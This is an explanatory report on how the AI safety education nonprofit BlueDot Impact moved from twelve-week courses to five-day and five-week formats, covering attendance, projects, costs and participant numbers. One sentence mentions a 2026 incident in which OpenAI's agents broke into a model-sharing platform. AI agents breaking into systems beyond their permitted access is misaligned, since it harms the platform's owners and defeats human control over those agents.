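# BlueDot Impact's move from twelve-week courses to five-day and five-week courses

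## The twelve-week course and its attendance record, up to October 2024

BlueDot Impact is a London nonprofit that runs free online courses for people who want to work on AI safety, which aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Until late 2024, its main courses took about twelve weeks of part-time study. BlueDot then added versions that people could finish in five days. Since 2025, it has offered AGI Strategy, a 25-hour introductory course that participants take either over five days or part-time over five weeks. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do.)

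### From a reading group to a course

The course began as an attempt to fix a struggling AI safety reading group in Cambridge, England. Members met to discuss a paper or blog post. Newcomers lacked the background and stopped coming, while experienced members kept explaining the same basics. In November 2020 Dewi Erwan of Effective Altruism Cambridge discussed the problem with Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at the university. Erwan's group was a local branch of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Ngo offered to put together a structured curriculum.

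Ten organisers of AI safety groups tried out the course from January to March 2021 in two cohorts, the small groups that meet for live discussions. For the second round, that summer, Erwan expected around 50 applications and received more than 250. The round had 168 participants and 28 facilitators, who led the cohorts' discussions. Participants had seven weekly 90-minute discussions, with about two hours of reading for each, followed by an optional four-week project. About 71% of them attended at least three quarters of the discussions. In 2022 the team offered 342 places.

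The same team founded BlueDot Impact in August 2022 so that it could work only on the courses. In its launch announcement, BlueDot said that people would be more likely to change careers if they engaged with a field together "over a sustained period". It ran two AI courses under the name AI Safety Fundamentals: one on alignment, the technical problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and one on governance, the policies and institutions that might keep AI development safe.

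The courses were part-time for a more practical reason. BlueDot Impact's report on 2023 explained that they took about five hours a week for two to three months because it expected the most ambitious and skilled people to hold demanding jobs already. This is a reason to keep the weekly hours low, but the courses ran for many weeks because of the amount of material, which came to 60 hours over twelve weeks at five hours each.

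### What a participant did

Applicants filled in an online form, and BlueDot Impact decided mostly on their answers to three open questions. Applications for the March 2024 alignment course closed on 7 February, and every applicant had a decision by 16 February. Successful applicants confirmed their place by entering the hours they had free each week. BlueDot then used software to group each participant with five to seven others who had similar knowledge of the subject and a facilitator who knew more, at a time that suited them all.

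The cohort first met for an icebreaker, with short one-to-one conversations and a discussion of how the group wanted to work. In each week of the learning phase that followed, participants did two to three hours of reading and exercises on their own schedule, then joined a video call of almost two hours.

BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* for March 2024 schedules 15 minutes of these calls for questions from the reading, two longer activities with a five-minute break between them, and 15 minutes for takeaways. One activity was a role-play in which a secretive company was about to release an AI that could do many remote jobs, and the cohort had 24 hours to agree on a plan. In another, participants paired off and taught each other about a case of an AI system going wrong, then some explained their partner's case to the whole group. Participants said this pushed them to prepare, because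 anyone who had not done the exercise beforehand had nothing to teach.

During the project phase, in the last four weeks, participants worked on something of their own, such as a small piece of research or a policy proposal, and met weekly to set goals and exchange comments. BlueDot gave certificates for attendance, projects or both. It estimated its cost at roughly £600 per participant on the web page for AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Course*, which had the same structure.

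### Attendance and projects, 2023 to 2024

At the start of 2023, BlueDot did not track attendance. During that year it built a video-call system that recorded who attended, so the alignment rounds of March and June 2024 are the first for which it had firm figures. Adam Jones of BlueDot reviewed both rounds. *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) reported the best attendance BlueDot had seen. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reported slightly lower attendance in the learning phase and many more finished projects.

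| Round | Present at last learning session | Submitted a project |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, February 2023 | 44% (estimate) | 17% |
| Pandemics, October 2023 | 62% | 25% |
| Alignment, March 2024 | 74% | 36% |
| Alignment, June 2024 | 67% | 50% |

The pandemics course was a pilot for 100 professionals in medicine, public health and synthetic biology. Jones gives no head counts for the three alignment rounds, but a trial allows a rough estimate for the June 2024 round. BlueDot Impact ran the trial in that round's project phase, which began around the end of August. It received 82 project proposals and sent staff comments on a random half of them. Of the 41 participants or teams with comments, 78% submitted a project, and of the 40 without comments, 85% did, for a total of about 66 projects. Jones reports that half of all participants submitted a project, so if most worked alone, the round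 had roughly 130 people. For the March round, the closest figure to a head count is the number of applications, which was over a thousand.

Jones compared attendance at session 8 in the two rounds, which was 71% in March and 67% in June, and suspected that an extra week had caused the drop. BlueDot had added a session to the learning phase, on making AI systems robust and keeping control of them, partly because most of its courses had eight sessions and this one had seven. The 71% doesn't match the earlier review, in which Jones put March attendance at 74% for session 7, the last of the learning phase, and 54% for session 8, the first of the project phase. The discrepancy may come from numbering the sessions differently.

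Either way, the fall is small. In a group of 130, four percentage points is about five people and seven points is about nine, and chance alone could produce a difference like that between two rounds. Jones was also unsure, thinking that the extra week "probably did" lower attendance but that June had plausibly done better than March, because people had stayed for longer.

Other comparisons tell against length as the main cause. The alignment course of February 2023 also had eight weeks of discussion, and by BlueDot's estimate only 44% of participants were still there at the end of them. The June 2024 course kept 67% over the same number of weeks. Within the March round, the losses did not build up steadily as they would if people were simply wearing out. Attendance slipped from 75% to 74% between sessions 6 and 7, then dropped to 54% in a single week, when the project phase began. By the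 last project session it was 39%. (Some of the missing were still at work. Jones heard of participants who met their facilitator alone or skipped meetings to get on with the project.)

BlueDot also broke up the cohorts that week. It regrouped participants with others working on similar projects, thinking they could help each other more. Participants had to adjust to a new meeting time and people they didn't know, and several of them, along with their facilitators, told BlueDot the change was a mistake. For June, BlueDot kept each cohort together to the end. It also gave participants examples of good past projects, templates for the proposal and the write-up, and weekly check-ins where they set their own goals.

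The share of participants who submitted a project rose from 36% to 50%, and the share whose project the judges rated highly rose from 15% to 28%. Both rose even though the June course was longer, with an extra learning session and a five-week project phase. The extra session may have led less committed participants to drop out before projects began. That could explain why attendance fell less sharply at the start of the project phase, but not the higher submission rate, which is calculated from everyone on the course, including those who dropped out.

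Jones credited the stable cohorts, templates and check-ins, but BlueDot had changed them all at once and Jones was unsure which had worked. The trial of staff comments rules out one possible cause, since commenting on proposals made no significant difference to how many projects people finished or how good they were. The earlier rise, from 17% to 36%, is harder to interpret because the task had changed. BlueDot described its February 2023 projects as "totally unstructured and not helpful", and they had tended to be more about career planning than research.

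An extra week may have lost BlueDot a few participants, but the way it handled the move into projects seems to have mattered much more. BlueDot never ran the same course at two lengths side by side, so no round tested the effect of length alone. Jones compared BlueDot's figures with those for open online courses, where 2% to 15% of people usually complete an eight-week course and 1% to 8% a twelve-week one. Those rates hint that longer courses lose more people, but anyone can enrol on an open course with a click, whereas BlueDot selected its participants and gave them a group that expected them each week.

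There is also little testimony from people who dropped out. BlueDot Impact invited several of them when it interviewed participants in the June round, but none replied. Participants who stayed complained about time, but mostly about the hours within each week. Some readings took longer than BlueDot had estimated, and some participants found the 20 hours set aside for a project too few.

### Who kept coming

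Professionals had the best attendance, which suggests that twelve weeks was not too long for busy people. Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, found that professionals attended 7.6 sessions on average and had 1.8 absences, while undergraduates attended 5.9 and had 3.2. A handful of high-school students, whom BlueDot had chosen partly for their apparent commitment, attended 4.5 sessions and had 3.4 absences.

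Part of the gap between professionals and undergraduates comes from people who never attended a session. Excluding them, professionals averaged 8.5 sessions and undergraduates 7.6, a difference of only about one session. The change in the averages implies that more than one in five undergraduates never attended, compared with roughly one in ten professionals.

Jones offered three explanations. Most professionals work standard hours, while an undergraduate's timetable changes from term to term and week to week. Professionals who sign up for an online course may also be more serious about it than the average student, and they have had more practice at keeping appointments. The first explanation supports BlueDot's original case for part-time study, since a fixed weekly slot fits well around a regular job. But the second weakens that case, because professionals who were put off by three months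 of evening calls presumably never applied, so the attendance figures don't include them.

The applicants BlueDot rated most highly did not attend more reliably than the rest. About 28% of them missed at most one session, compared with 30% of the others. Based on interviews, Jones guessed that these people were keener but also busier, often with senior posts, and that the two effects cancelled out. Some saw no need for a project because their job already involved similar work. BlueDot had been right that its preferred participants were busy, but even at five hours a week, the course was not easy for them to fit in. PhD students, whose time is probably the most flexible, had the highest rate of good projects, at 27%, compared with 6% for postdocs and professors.

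### Missed weeks and the cost of flexibility

People with jobs could manage a fixed weekly meeting because they could join another cohort in any week they couldn't make their usual slot. They had between 10 and 30 cohorts to choose from, depending on the size of the course. Each week's sessions ran from Sunday to Saturday, so someone away for one weekend could attend on the weekend before or after.

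Participants made 1,052 requests to switch in the March 2024 round, according to Jones (2024), *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*. Software handled most of them, but 15%, or about 158, needed a member of staff. At the start of 2023, each switch had taken five to ten minutes by hand. At that rate, all 1,052 requests would have taken 88 to 175 hours, and the 158 would have taken 13 to 26 hours.

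Requests for a manual switch usually reached staff because none of the open sessions suited the participant. Staff then had to choose between overfilling a cohort and placing the participant with people whose level of knowledge was very different. Software faults led to more requests. Later in the course, BlueDot made participants give a reason before asking for a manual switch, and the number of requests fell, though Jones recognised that some people might skip the week instead. Switching was also the most common subject of the roughly 550 emails and messages that participants sent to the core team.

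Falling attendance also affected the participants who stayed. Attendance fell unevenly, and some cohorts became too small to hold a discussion, so BlueDot disbanded them and moved their members to other cohorts. People lost their group or their usual meeting time, and in one case in the June round, the cohort and its facilitator had little warning and no chance to continue. A March participant reported having only two or three regulars in the group. Some of those who switched felt welcome in their new cohorts, while others felt less connected and spoke less. The weekly discussions were meant to keep people coming because others expected them, and each switch or merger slightly weakened that incentive.

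In March, BlueDot also introduced a rule that automatically removed anyone who missed two sessions in a row, but a bug sent removal notices to people who had done nothing wrong, and Jones found no clear sign that absences had fallen. BlueDot Impact's *Blog posts* include a more radical proposal by Jones to split the course into modules, so that people could commit to less at a time. It is dated 16 September 2024, when the June round still had weeks to run.

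## Splitting the course and trying five-day versions, 2024 to February 2025

### Why Jones wanted to split the course

In a September 2024 proposal, Jones detailed what BlueDot thought was wrong with its long courses. BlueDot Impact published it as "a proposal, not a plan" and left many details open. Jones had the idea while designing a course on AI regulation, which meant writing the same introductory sessions yet again.

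At the time, the alignment and governance courses each had four weeks of introduction, four weeks on their own subject and five weeks of projects. The introduction and projects were much the same in both. Jones put the overlap at almost two thirds, and by week count it was nine out of thirteen. Without the projects, the overlap was half, and Jones accepted that a participant could do a different project each time. Still, people who took both courses complained about the repetition, some hesitated to apply for a second course because of it, and staff had to maintain two versions of similar sessions.

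Jones also thought the format kept people from starting. Someone who had just missed a round could wait about three months for the next one and lose interest. The longest wait had once been about a year. Only about half of the people who reached the application form from a LinkedIn advertisement applied. BlueDot also had to judge borderline applicants from a form, when it would have learned more by seeing them in the first few sessions. Jones also cited evidence that fewer people signed up for one long course than for two shorter ones when other groups ran BlueDot's courses. The proposal includes no figures for this, though Jones thought BlueDot could easily test it.

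Participants who had already started could also drop out because the course was long. Retention tends to fall as a course goes on, and a longer course leaves more time for an emergency to interrupt it. Because rounds were three months apart, participants who became busy were reluctant to defer, so they might carry on with less commitment. Those who left halfway would have to repeat several weeks of material if they returned, and some might never come back.

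Suppose interruptions force 2% of the remaining participants to stop each week. A twelve-week course would lose about 22% of them and a four-week course about 8%. Someone who takes three four-week courses in a row still has a 22% chance of being interrupted, but would lose at most one module's work. Splitting a course therefore raises the completion rate of each part almost automatically, without necessarily raising the number of people who finish all of it. Jones recognised this problem for projects, warning that fewer people might go on to do one if it became a separate course.

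### An introduction, specialist courses and separate projects

Jones proposed moving the shared material into an introductory course on transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. The five sessions would cover how developers build AI systems, what they are building and why, the risks, the benefits, and the main areas of AI safety. Anyone could start at any time and work alone, without an application or a facilitator. Software or other participants would mark the assignments, and extra readings and exercises would make up for the lack of discussions. Jones thought discussions would probably help, but that offering them would mean bringing back the application form, because too many people would want a place.

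The alignment and governance courses would keep their facilitators and application process but shrink to about four weeks of specialist material each. BlueDot could then start them every month, if it improved its systems enough to handle the extra administration. It could also add a new subject, such as AI regulation, by writing only four weeks of content.

Projects would become a separate course, which people could take several times or not at all. Jones knew a couple of people who would have benefited from the main course but hadn't applied, because they already worked on AI safety and saw little value in a project. Separate projects could also take different forms, such as a hackathon or an "intensive writing week". Jones was less sure of the benefits of splitting off projects than of splitting off the introduction, and suggested BlueDot could do one without the other.

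The proposal did not include a five-day course. The introduction had five sessions but no timetable, and the only concentrated formats were for projects. BlueDot had already considered one of these, since its June 2024 fundraising document, *Case for Support*, included a plan to try the project phase as a weekend hackathon that summer. Jones's arguments favour shorter courses that start more often, but none of them depends on people studying every day, and a four-week course starting every month would have satisfied most of them.

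### The five-day courses

Eleven weeks after the proposal, BlueDot began its first five-day course, Intro to Transformative AI, which ran from 2 to 6 December 2024. BlueDot Impact's *Launching a 5-day Intro to Transformative AI course* advertised 20 places and three hours of work a day. The curriculum resembled Jones's shared introduction. The course page, *Intro to Transformative AI*, lists three opening units on how AI systems work, what people are building and why, and the promise of AI. But participants had to apply, keep to fixed dates and join discussions led by a facilitator, whereas the proposal had included open enrolment and self-paced study.

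BlueDot then ran a five-day alignment course for people with machine learning skills from 9 to 13 December, again with 20 places. Dewi Erwan (2024) announced it in *Fast-track your path to technical AI safety research* five days before it began, and warned that BlueDot was experimenting with the format and might not repeat it.

BlueDot repeated it under the name Fast-Track and added versions on governance and economics. It also created a Writing Intensive for people who had already taken one of its AI safety courses.

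| Five-day course | Main audience | Advertised dates |
|---|---|---|
| Intro to Transformative AI | Newcomers | From 2 December 2024 |
| Alignment | People with machine learning experience | 9–13 December 2024, then eight weekly rounds from 6 January to 28 February 2025 |
| Governance | Policy and technical professionals | Six rounds between 13 January and 28 February 2025 |
| Economics | Economists | Rolling applications |
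| Writing Intensive | People who had taken a BlueDot course | Four weekly rounds from 3 to 28 March 2025 |

BlueDot explained why participants might want to study this fast, though this doesn't establish why it chose to offer the format. *AI Governance Fast-Track* was partly for policy professionals who faced unexpected questions about AI and had to learn the subject quickly. *Economics of Transformative AI Fast-Track* was for economists who enjoy "rapid, focused immersion". BlueDot referred anyone who could not spare 15 hours in one week to its twelve-week governance course, so at this stage the five-day courses were an addition to the long ones.

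According to BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment Fast-Track*, participants spent two hours each day from Monday to Friday on readings and exercises, then 1.5 hours on a video call with a facilitator and about five other participants, at a time that suited the group. That makes 17.5 hours over the week, though BlueDot gave the total as around 15, which matches the three hours a day it advertised for the introductory course. BlueDot said participants could fit the work around a full-time job, but with an eight-hour working day, that would mean 11.5 hours of work and study a day for five days.

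The Fast-Tracks on alignment and governance assumed that participants had taken the introductory course or knew its contents. A newcomer who took the introductory course and then a Fast-Track would study for a little over 30 hours and attend ten discussions in two weeks. That was only slightly less study time than the learning phase of the twelve-week course, which took 32 to 40 hours and had eight discussions. The five-day courses mainly removed the project and the days off between sessions.

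BlueDot Impact's Writing Intensive brought back a small project. Participants could arrive without a topic, but were expected to publish an article by the end of the week about something they had learned. The course had the same daily hours as a Fast-Track. An experienced writer led the discussions, and an AI safety expert commented on articles submitted by the deadline. Participants had ten hours for independent work, half of what BlueDot had allowed for a project in the June 2024 alignment round. That may have been enough, since explaining an idea from a course is easier than doing research, but the article would not be equivalent to a piece of research.

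The certificate rules also differed. Fast-Track participants had to attend all five discussions and complete the required readings and exercises, so anyone who missed a single call could miss out on the certificate. In March 2024, according to Jones, BlueDot gave certificates to people who attended almost all the learning sessions, or who attended most of them and submitted a project of at least moderate quality. Fast-Track participants could ask for a different discussion time, but 20 participants form only three or four cohorts, while people on the long course could switch between 10 to 30.

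For economics, BlueDot offered a five-day and a nine-week version at about the same time. The nine-week version, BlueDot Impact's *Economics of Transformative AI*, had five weeks of reading and discussion, at about five hours a week, followed by a four-week project. BlueDot Impact's *Economics of TAI Fast-Track* advertised the nine-week version as also having additional content and longer discussions, so any difference in results could have come from the content as easily as from the pace.

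### Shorter waits and the number of places

The five-day courses greatly reduced waiting times. Applications for the March 2024 alignment course had closed 25 days before it began. For a Fast-Track, applications closed on Thursday, BlueDot made its decisions by Friday, and the course began on Monday, four days after the deadline. Someone who just missed the deadline for a weekly round could start the next one 11 days after that deadline, whereas on the long courses they might have waited three months.

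BlueDot had already shortened the gap without shortening the course. In the March 2024 round, the first cohort met 20 days after applications closed, and Jones reports that this fell to 15 days in the June round. But faster administration could do little for someone who arrived just after a deadline, because staff had to finish most of the current round before starting the next.

It's hard to tell how many people BlueDot had been losing to the wait. Jones reported that 93% of people with a confirmed place in March 2024 reached their icebreaker session, though the attendance averages for that round imply that more than 7% never took part. Either way, most people with a place waited for it. Any large gain from shortening the wait would have to come from people who saw the start date and never applied, and BlueDot had no count of them.

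Starting courses more often does not necessarily mean that more people finish. If each of the eight alignment rounds in January and February 2025 had 20 places, as the December round did, BlueDot could have taught 160 people in eight weeks. That is slightly more than the rough estimate of 130 participants for the June 2024 alignment round, but far fewer than the 400 students per round that BlueDot used in its *Case for Support* when asking for donations.

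Facilitators' time also limited how many cohorts could run at once. On the weekly alignment course, most facilitators led one or two cohorts, while Teaching Fellows, who worked on part-time to full-time contracts, led five to ten, according to BlueDot Impact's *Teaching Fellow, AI Alignment*. Two-hour calls with ten cohorts would take 20 hours a week. A Fast-Track cohort needed 7.5 hours of calls in one week, so the same 20 hours would cover only two or three cohorts.

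A Teaching Fellow with ten weekly cohorts of six to eight people would take 60 to 80 people through the eight-week learning phase in 160 hours of calls. The same hours would cover about 21 Fast-Track cohorts, or roughly 125 people in groups of six, but each person would get less than half as much discussion. If they all needed the introductory course first, with calls of the same length, the same hours would cover only about 64 people. For a similar amount of teaching, the five-day format would therefore save facilitators almost no time. BlueDot could teach more people if participants needed only one of the two courses, or if it recruited more facilitators and offered more places.

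BlueDot Impact's job advertisement for the five-day courses, *Teaching Fellow, AI Safety*, offered work that could last all year because BlueDot aimed to run the courses back-to-back. BlueDot needed people at almost any hour of the day or night. In June 2024 it reported that it had trained 800 people in 2023 and expected to train about 3,000 in 2024 and 5,000 in 2025. The wish to teach more people may well have encouraged it to try shorter courses, but BlueDot set those targets months before the first five-day course and planned to reach them by hiring more Teaching Fellows.

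### The stated cost and the last Fast-Tracks

BlueDot put the cost of a Fast-Track at roughly £600 per participant, and participants could choose to pay something at the end. It published the same figure for the twelve-week governance course, the nine-week economics course and the Writing Intensive. That would be about £10 per hour of study for a 60-hour course and £34 for a 17.5-hour one, so BlueDot more likely used one average for all its courses. Before any five-day course existed, BlueDot had already expected, in its *Case for Support*, that the cost per student would fall from £1,200 to £550. The £600 figure is therefore no evidence that shorter courses were cheaper.

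BlueDot ran the final rounds of its alignment and governance Fast-Tracks in the week of 24 February 2025, less than three months after its first five-day alignment course. It announced this on the course pages without giving a reason, and invited people to register their interest in future rounds. The dates would fit low demand, a shortage of facilitators or a planned end to the experiment.

Another possible reason is a wider review of the courses. BlueDot Impact's *Course portfolio vision*, published later in 2025, traces the review to OpenAI's announcement in December 2024 of o3, a model with unusually strong results in mathematics and coding. BlueDot concluded that its courses were not comprehensive enough for the pace of AI progress, and interviewed more than 50 experts about what to teach. That account does not mention the Fast-Tracks, so the connection is a guess. Dissatisfaction with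 the five-day pace seems less likely, because BlueDot scheduled the Writing Intensive for each of the four weeks that followed.

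## One 25-hour course at two speeds, 2025 to December 2026

### Why BlueDot rebuilt its courses

BlueDot's 2025 review was mainly about what it should teach. After OpenAI announced o3, BlueDot asked more than 50 experts how soon AI might be capable enough to pose major risks, how costly it would be to control, how quickly the most advanced capabilities would reach people who might misuse them, and how much evidence governments would need before acting. BlueDot reports that the suggested strategies conflicted. Those most worried about misuse favoured central government control of AI, while those most worried about concentrated power preferred to leave development decentralised and make society more resilient.

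BlueDot chose an approach that didn't depend on either side being right. Engineers of nuclear reactors and aircraft use "defence in depth", meaning several independent safeguards, so that if one fails another may still work. BlueDot's version for AI had five layers: preventing the training of dangerous models, detecting dangerous capabilities, constraining what AI systems can do, helping society withstand attacks, and adapting to the wider changes AI brings. Building these layers would take specialists as different as treaty negotiators, cybersecurity experts and economists.

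BlueDot therefore planned courses at three levels: a two-hour introduction open to everyone; four foundation courses, on AGI strategy, governance, technical safety and "defensive engineering"; and advanced programmes on narrower problems.

This argument supports teaching more subjects but not shortening courses, since a wider range of material would, if anything, take more hours. Urgency might favour shorter courses, because graduates could start work sooner, but BlueDot did not make that case in its plan. Nor did it mention attendance or dropping out, which had been among Jones's main reasons for proposing modules in September 2024, three months before o3. By the time BlueDot published the plan, Jones had left to work on safety at Anthropic.

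Even so, the new portfolio looks a lot like Jones's proposal, with a short introduction for anyone, a shared foundation and separate specialist courses. BlueDot may have kept the idea and found a new reason for it. The two arguments also partly support each other, because when the field changes quickly, one shared introduction is easier to rewrite than the opening weeks of several courses.

### The launch of AGI Strategy

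BlueDot Impact launched AGI Strategy in autumn 2025, with an application deadline of 19 September, and gave 27 October as the start of the second round. That is five weeks after the first Monday following the deadline, which would fit a five-week first round. However, a participant in a pilot group that autumn described six weeks of study.

The five-day pace is harder to date. Before the second round began, BlueDot invited seven people to its office for a five-day, in-person version of the course. On the first day, staff realised they were running an incubator, a programme to help people start new organisations. By Wednesday the group was developing and pitching project ideas, which BlueDot admitted was disorienting for people who had signed up for a course. The week shows that BlueDot was already thinking of a five-day version, but it barely tested one because the group had switched to project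 work by midweek.

BlueDot kept the incubator as a separate programme and used AGI Strategy to find people for it. Staff planned to interview participants who wrote good problem statements during the course. Jones had wanted to judge applicants in a similar way.

BlueDot Impact's *Announcing Incubator Week v2* reported over 2,000 applications for AGI Strategy and the new technical course by that autumn. The March 2024 alignment round alone had received more than a thousand, so it isn't clear that the shorter format drew more interest.

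BlueDot also began running courses monthly in 2025, according to its *About us* page. This cut the wait for someone who had just missed a round to about a month, for both the five-day and five-week versions.

### What participants do at each pace

BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* course has five units. For each one, participants spend three hours reading and writing, then join about eight peers and an AI safety expert for a two-hour video call. Participants can take one unit a day for five days or one a week for five weeks, with the same content.

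BlueDot describes the five-day pace as "for people who can clear a week and want to move fast". It recommends the five-week pace to people fitting the course around other commitments. This is more cautious than its advice on the Fast-Tracks, which it had said people could take alongside full-time work. Taking the five-day version of AGI Strategy alongside a 40-hour job would mean a 65-hour week.

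The five-week pace takes about five hours a week, the same as the twelve-week course. BlueDot originally chose part-time study because the people it most wanted already had demanding jobs, and that reason still applies to the current course.

The units in BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* cover the race to build AGI, what drives AI progress, how AI could cause serious harm, strategies for the transition to AGI, and how to start contributing. In an earlier version, the fourth unit covered defence in depth, the framework behind the whole redesign. BlueDot has since replaced it with a unit that compares several strategies and the objections to them.

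The earlier version also gave a time estimate for each part. The second unit's parts took 30, 65 and 80 minutes, or just under three hours in total. The third unit had 90 minutes of shared work and four optional topics of 45 to 85 minutes, so a participant who chose one topic would need between 2 hours 15 minutes and 2 hours 55 minutes. These totals fit the advertised three hours, but participants in 2024 had found that some readings took longer than BlueDot estimated. An extra hour per unit would be a nuisance on the five-week schedule, but on the five-day schedule it would lengthen each day from five hours to six.

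BlueDot updates the course often. *AGI Strategy course*, AI Safety Montréal's local version of the curriculum, lists 27 core readings, 12 of them from 2026. The first unit includes a case study of the Hugging Face incident of summer 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models. The recent material supports BlueDot's claim that its material had to keep up with the field, whatever the length of the course.

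### The three formats compared

The table uses figures from AI Safety Fundamentals for the twelve-week governance course and from BlueDot Impact for the alignment Fast-Track. BlueDot Impact set the same hours for the governance Fast-Track. Group sizes do not include the facilitator.

| | Twelve-week course | Fast-Track | AGI Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total hours | 12 × 5 = about 60 | 5 × (2 + 1.5) = 17.5 | 5 × (3 + 2) = 25 |
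| Live hours | (8 × 2) + (4 × 1 to 2) = 20 to 24 | 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| Calendar length | 12 weeks | 5 days | 5 days or 5 weeks |
| Group size | About 6 | About 6 | About 9 |
| Project | 4 weeks, about 20 hours | None | None, but participants write an action plan |

AGI Strategy is about 35 hours shorter than the twelve-week course. The project accounts for 20 of those hours and the learning phase for up to 15. For part-time participants, the course is seven weeks shorter, and the project accounts for four of those weeks.

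Participants also have less time to talk. If everyone in a group spoke for the same amount of time and the facilitator said nothing, each person on the twelve-week course would have had 20 minutes per discussion, or 160 minutes over the learning phase. On AGI Strategy, each would have about 13 minutes per discussion, or 67 minutes in total. The Fast-Track had shorter calls but smaller groups, so each person would have had 75 minutes.

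Holding fewer discussions with larger groups saves facilitators' time. In the learning phase of the twelve-week course, a facilitator spent 16 hours on calls with about six people, or 2.7 hours per participant. AGI Strategy takes 10 hours of calls for about nine people, or 1.1 hours each. At those rates, 160 hours of calls would have taken about 60 people through the old learning phase and could now take about 144 through AGI Strategy. The saving is the same for the five-day and five-week versions.

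### Where the rest of the material went

BlueDot moved most of the specialist material into follow-on courses. Its *Technical AI Safety* course takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks. It covers much of what the old alignment course did, including how to train models to behave as intended, study their inner workings and test them for dangerous abilities. BlueDot strongly recommends taking AGI Strategy first but doesn't require it, so people who know the basics can skip it and avoid the repetition Jones had heard complaints about.

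BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* is longer, at about 40 hours. Each of its six units has four to five hours of reading and exercises and a two-hour discussion, which comes to six to seven hours a day at the six-day pace. An undated BlueDot overview lists the course at 25 hours, so BlueDot has apparently lengthened it. BlueDot now says its courses, which also include one on biosecurity, take 25 to 40 hours, either in "a single intensive week" or part-time.

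BlueDot Impact made the project phase a separate course, the *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, in which participants spend 25 hours on a project and publish a write-up. The undated overview lists 30 hours, so this course seems to have become shorter while the governance course became longer. Participants meet with about eight peers and an expert for an hour each week. Past participants have reproduced published findings and fixed problems in software that researchers use to study AI models.

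The sprint gives priority to graduates of the technical course, and most participants need to be comfortable with coding. Others can do a written project, such as a blog post about a BlueDot course. The sprint is therefore an imperfect replacement for the old governance projects, in which participants developed policy proposals with a group working on similar topics.

Someone who takes all three technical stages studies for longer than before:

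| Stage | Hours | Part-time length |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Strategy | 25 | 5 weeks |
| Technical AI Safety | 30 | 6 weeks |
| Project Sprint | 25 | 5 weeks, if done at 5 hours a week |
| Total | 80 | 16 weeks |

The old alignment course took about 60 hours over twelve weeks. In governance, AGI Strategy and the follow-on course together take 65 hours over eleven weeks, without a project. BlueDot has shortened the initial commitment for newcomers, while the full programme has grown. Whether people learn less than before depends on how many go on to a second course, and each new stage requires another application and gives people another chance to stop. Jones had seen this risk for projects in particular.

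### The 2025 grant and the number of people trained

In 2025, BlueDot raised far more money than it had before. The foundation Good Ventures records a three-year grant of $25,649,888, which the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended. That is about $8.5 million a year, compared with the $5 million BlueDot raised in 2024. The grant was for general support, so it didn't commit BlueDot to any particular course or pace, but it would have helped pay for writing several new courses at once.

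BlueDot's figures for how many people it has trained are hard to reconcile. It gave about 5,000 in its 2025 plan and now gives more than 10,000 on most of its website. On the AGI Strategy page, it cites both "10,000+ alumni" and 12,000 people trained.

If the yearly figures are right, there is little sign that shorter courses sped up growth. BlueDot Impact counts 400 people in 2022, 900 in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, or 4,800 by the end of 2024. Nearly all of them would have come before the first five-day course began that December. A total of 10,000 would then mean 5,200 more people over 2025 and 2026, or about 2,600 a year, fewer than in 2024. A total of 12,000 would mean about 3,600 a year, roughly the same as in 2024.

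But BlueDot Impact's *Course website consolidation*, which announced the end of the separate AI Safety Fundamentals site, gives 3,500 as the total up to then. If that was the total at the end of 2024, BlueDot trained only about 2,200 people that year, and its later growth looks much faster, at 3,250 to 4,250 people a year. It is therefore unclear from the public totals whether throughput rose.

It is also unclear whether BlueDot counts everyone who started a course as "trained" or only those who finished, and the larger totals might include people who took the short self-paced introduction. If 10,000 people started a course and attendance matched the June 2024 alignment round's rate of 67%, about 6,700 would attend the final discussion.

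### How other groups use the two paces

BlueDot Impact (2026) lets other groups run its courses without asking permission, provided they credit BlueDot and use their own branding. Participants in these independent versions don't get BlueDot's certificate, career support or online community.

AI Safety Montréal is teaching AGI Strategy on five Monday evenings, from 23 November to 21 December 2026. The group has 10 to 12 places and meets in person for three hours each week. This gives participants 15 hours of discussion in total, five more than on BlueDot's own course. AI Safety Montréal estimates the commitment at about five hours a week, which leaves about two hours a week for reading. There is only one group, so anyone who can't make a Monday has no other session to join.

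In *Reading group for BlueDot AGI Strategy curriculum*, Dillan, an independent organiser, announced two online groups that would take the faster pace, each covering one unit a day from 31 August to 4 September. Both met for an hour each evening, UK time, so participants had half as much discussion as on BlueDot's course. The short evening sessions make five consecutive days easier to fit around a job, provided people can still find time for the reading.

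BlueDot had already divided the curriculum into five units, so neither example is independent evidence that five sessions is the right number. Lens Academy, a free online school that focuses on the risk of AI systems escaping human control, arrived at similar formats with different material. In summer 2026, it advertised a course on forecasting and shaping the future of AI that people could take either over six weeks, at about five hours a week, or in five days. If both versions have the same content, the five-day one takes about six hours a day.

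Lens Academy has gone further than BlueDot in removing the wait. It has no application process, and its *Superintelligence risk education that scales* sets out a plan for people to start within days of signing up, once there are enough participants. Jones had expected open enrolment to end facilitated discussions, but Lens Academy is trying to keep them by recruiting volunteers to lead them.

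## What the shorter format gains and loses

### Signing up

People commit to less when they sign up for a shorter course, before they know whether they will like it, so more of them might apply, though the evidence for this is thin. The organiser of one effective altruism group advertised only the first four weeks of an eight-week introductory course, and guessed that this raised applications by 10% to 20%. The group also ran those four sessions in one week. Its one-week courses drew 25 applicants and its four-week courses drew 18. About a third of the applicants to each became standout participants, but the numbers are tiny, and the organiser thought too much else had differed to compare the two.

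Many American community colleges now teach a semester's material in about half the usual time. *Fast, Flexible Paths for Students* (Linden, 2026) brought together studies of these courses from California, Tennessee and Virginia. After adjustment for what each college offered, students aged 25 or over were 2.6 to 3.5 percentage points more likely than younger ones to enrol in a shortened course, and part-time students were 2.5 to 4 points more likely than full-time ones. Busy adults may therefore slightly prefer short courses, but most of these courses last seven or eight weeks, which is a different commitment from giving up most of one week for BlueDot's five-day course.

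### Finishing

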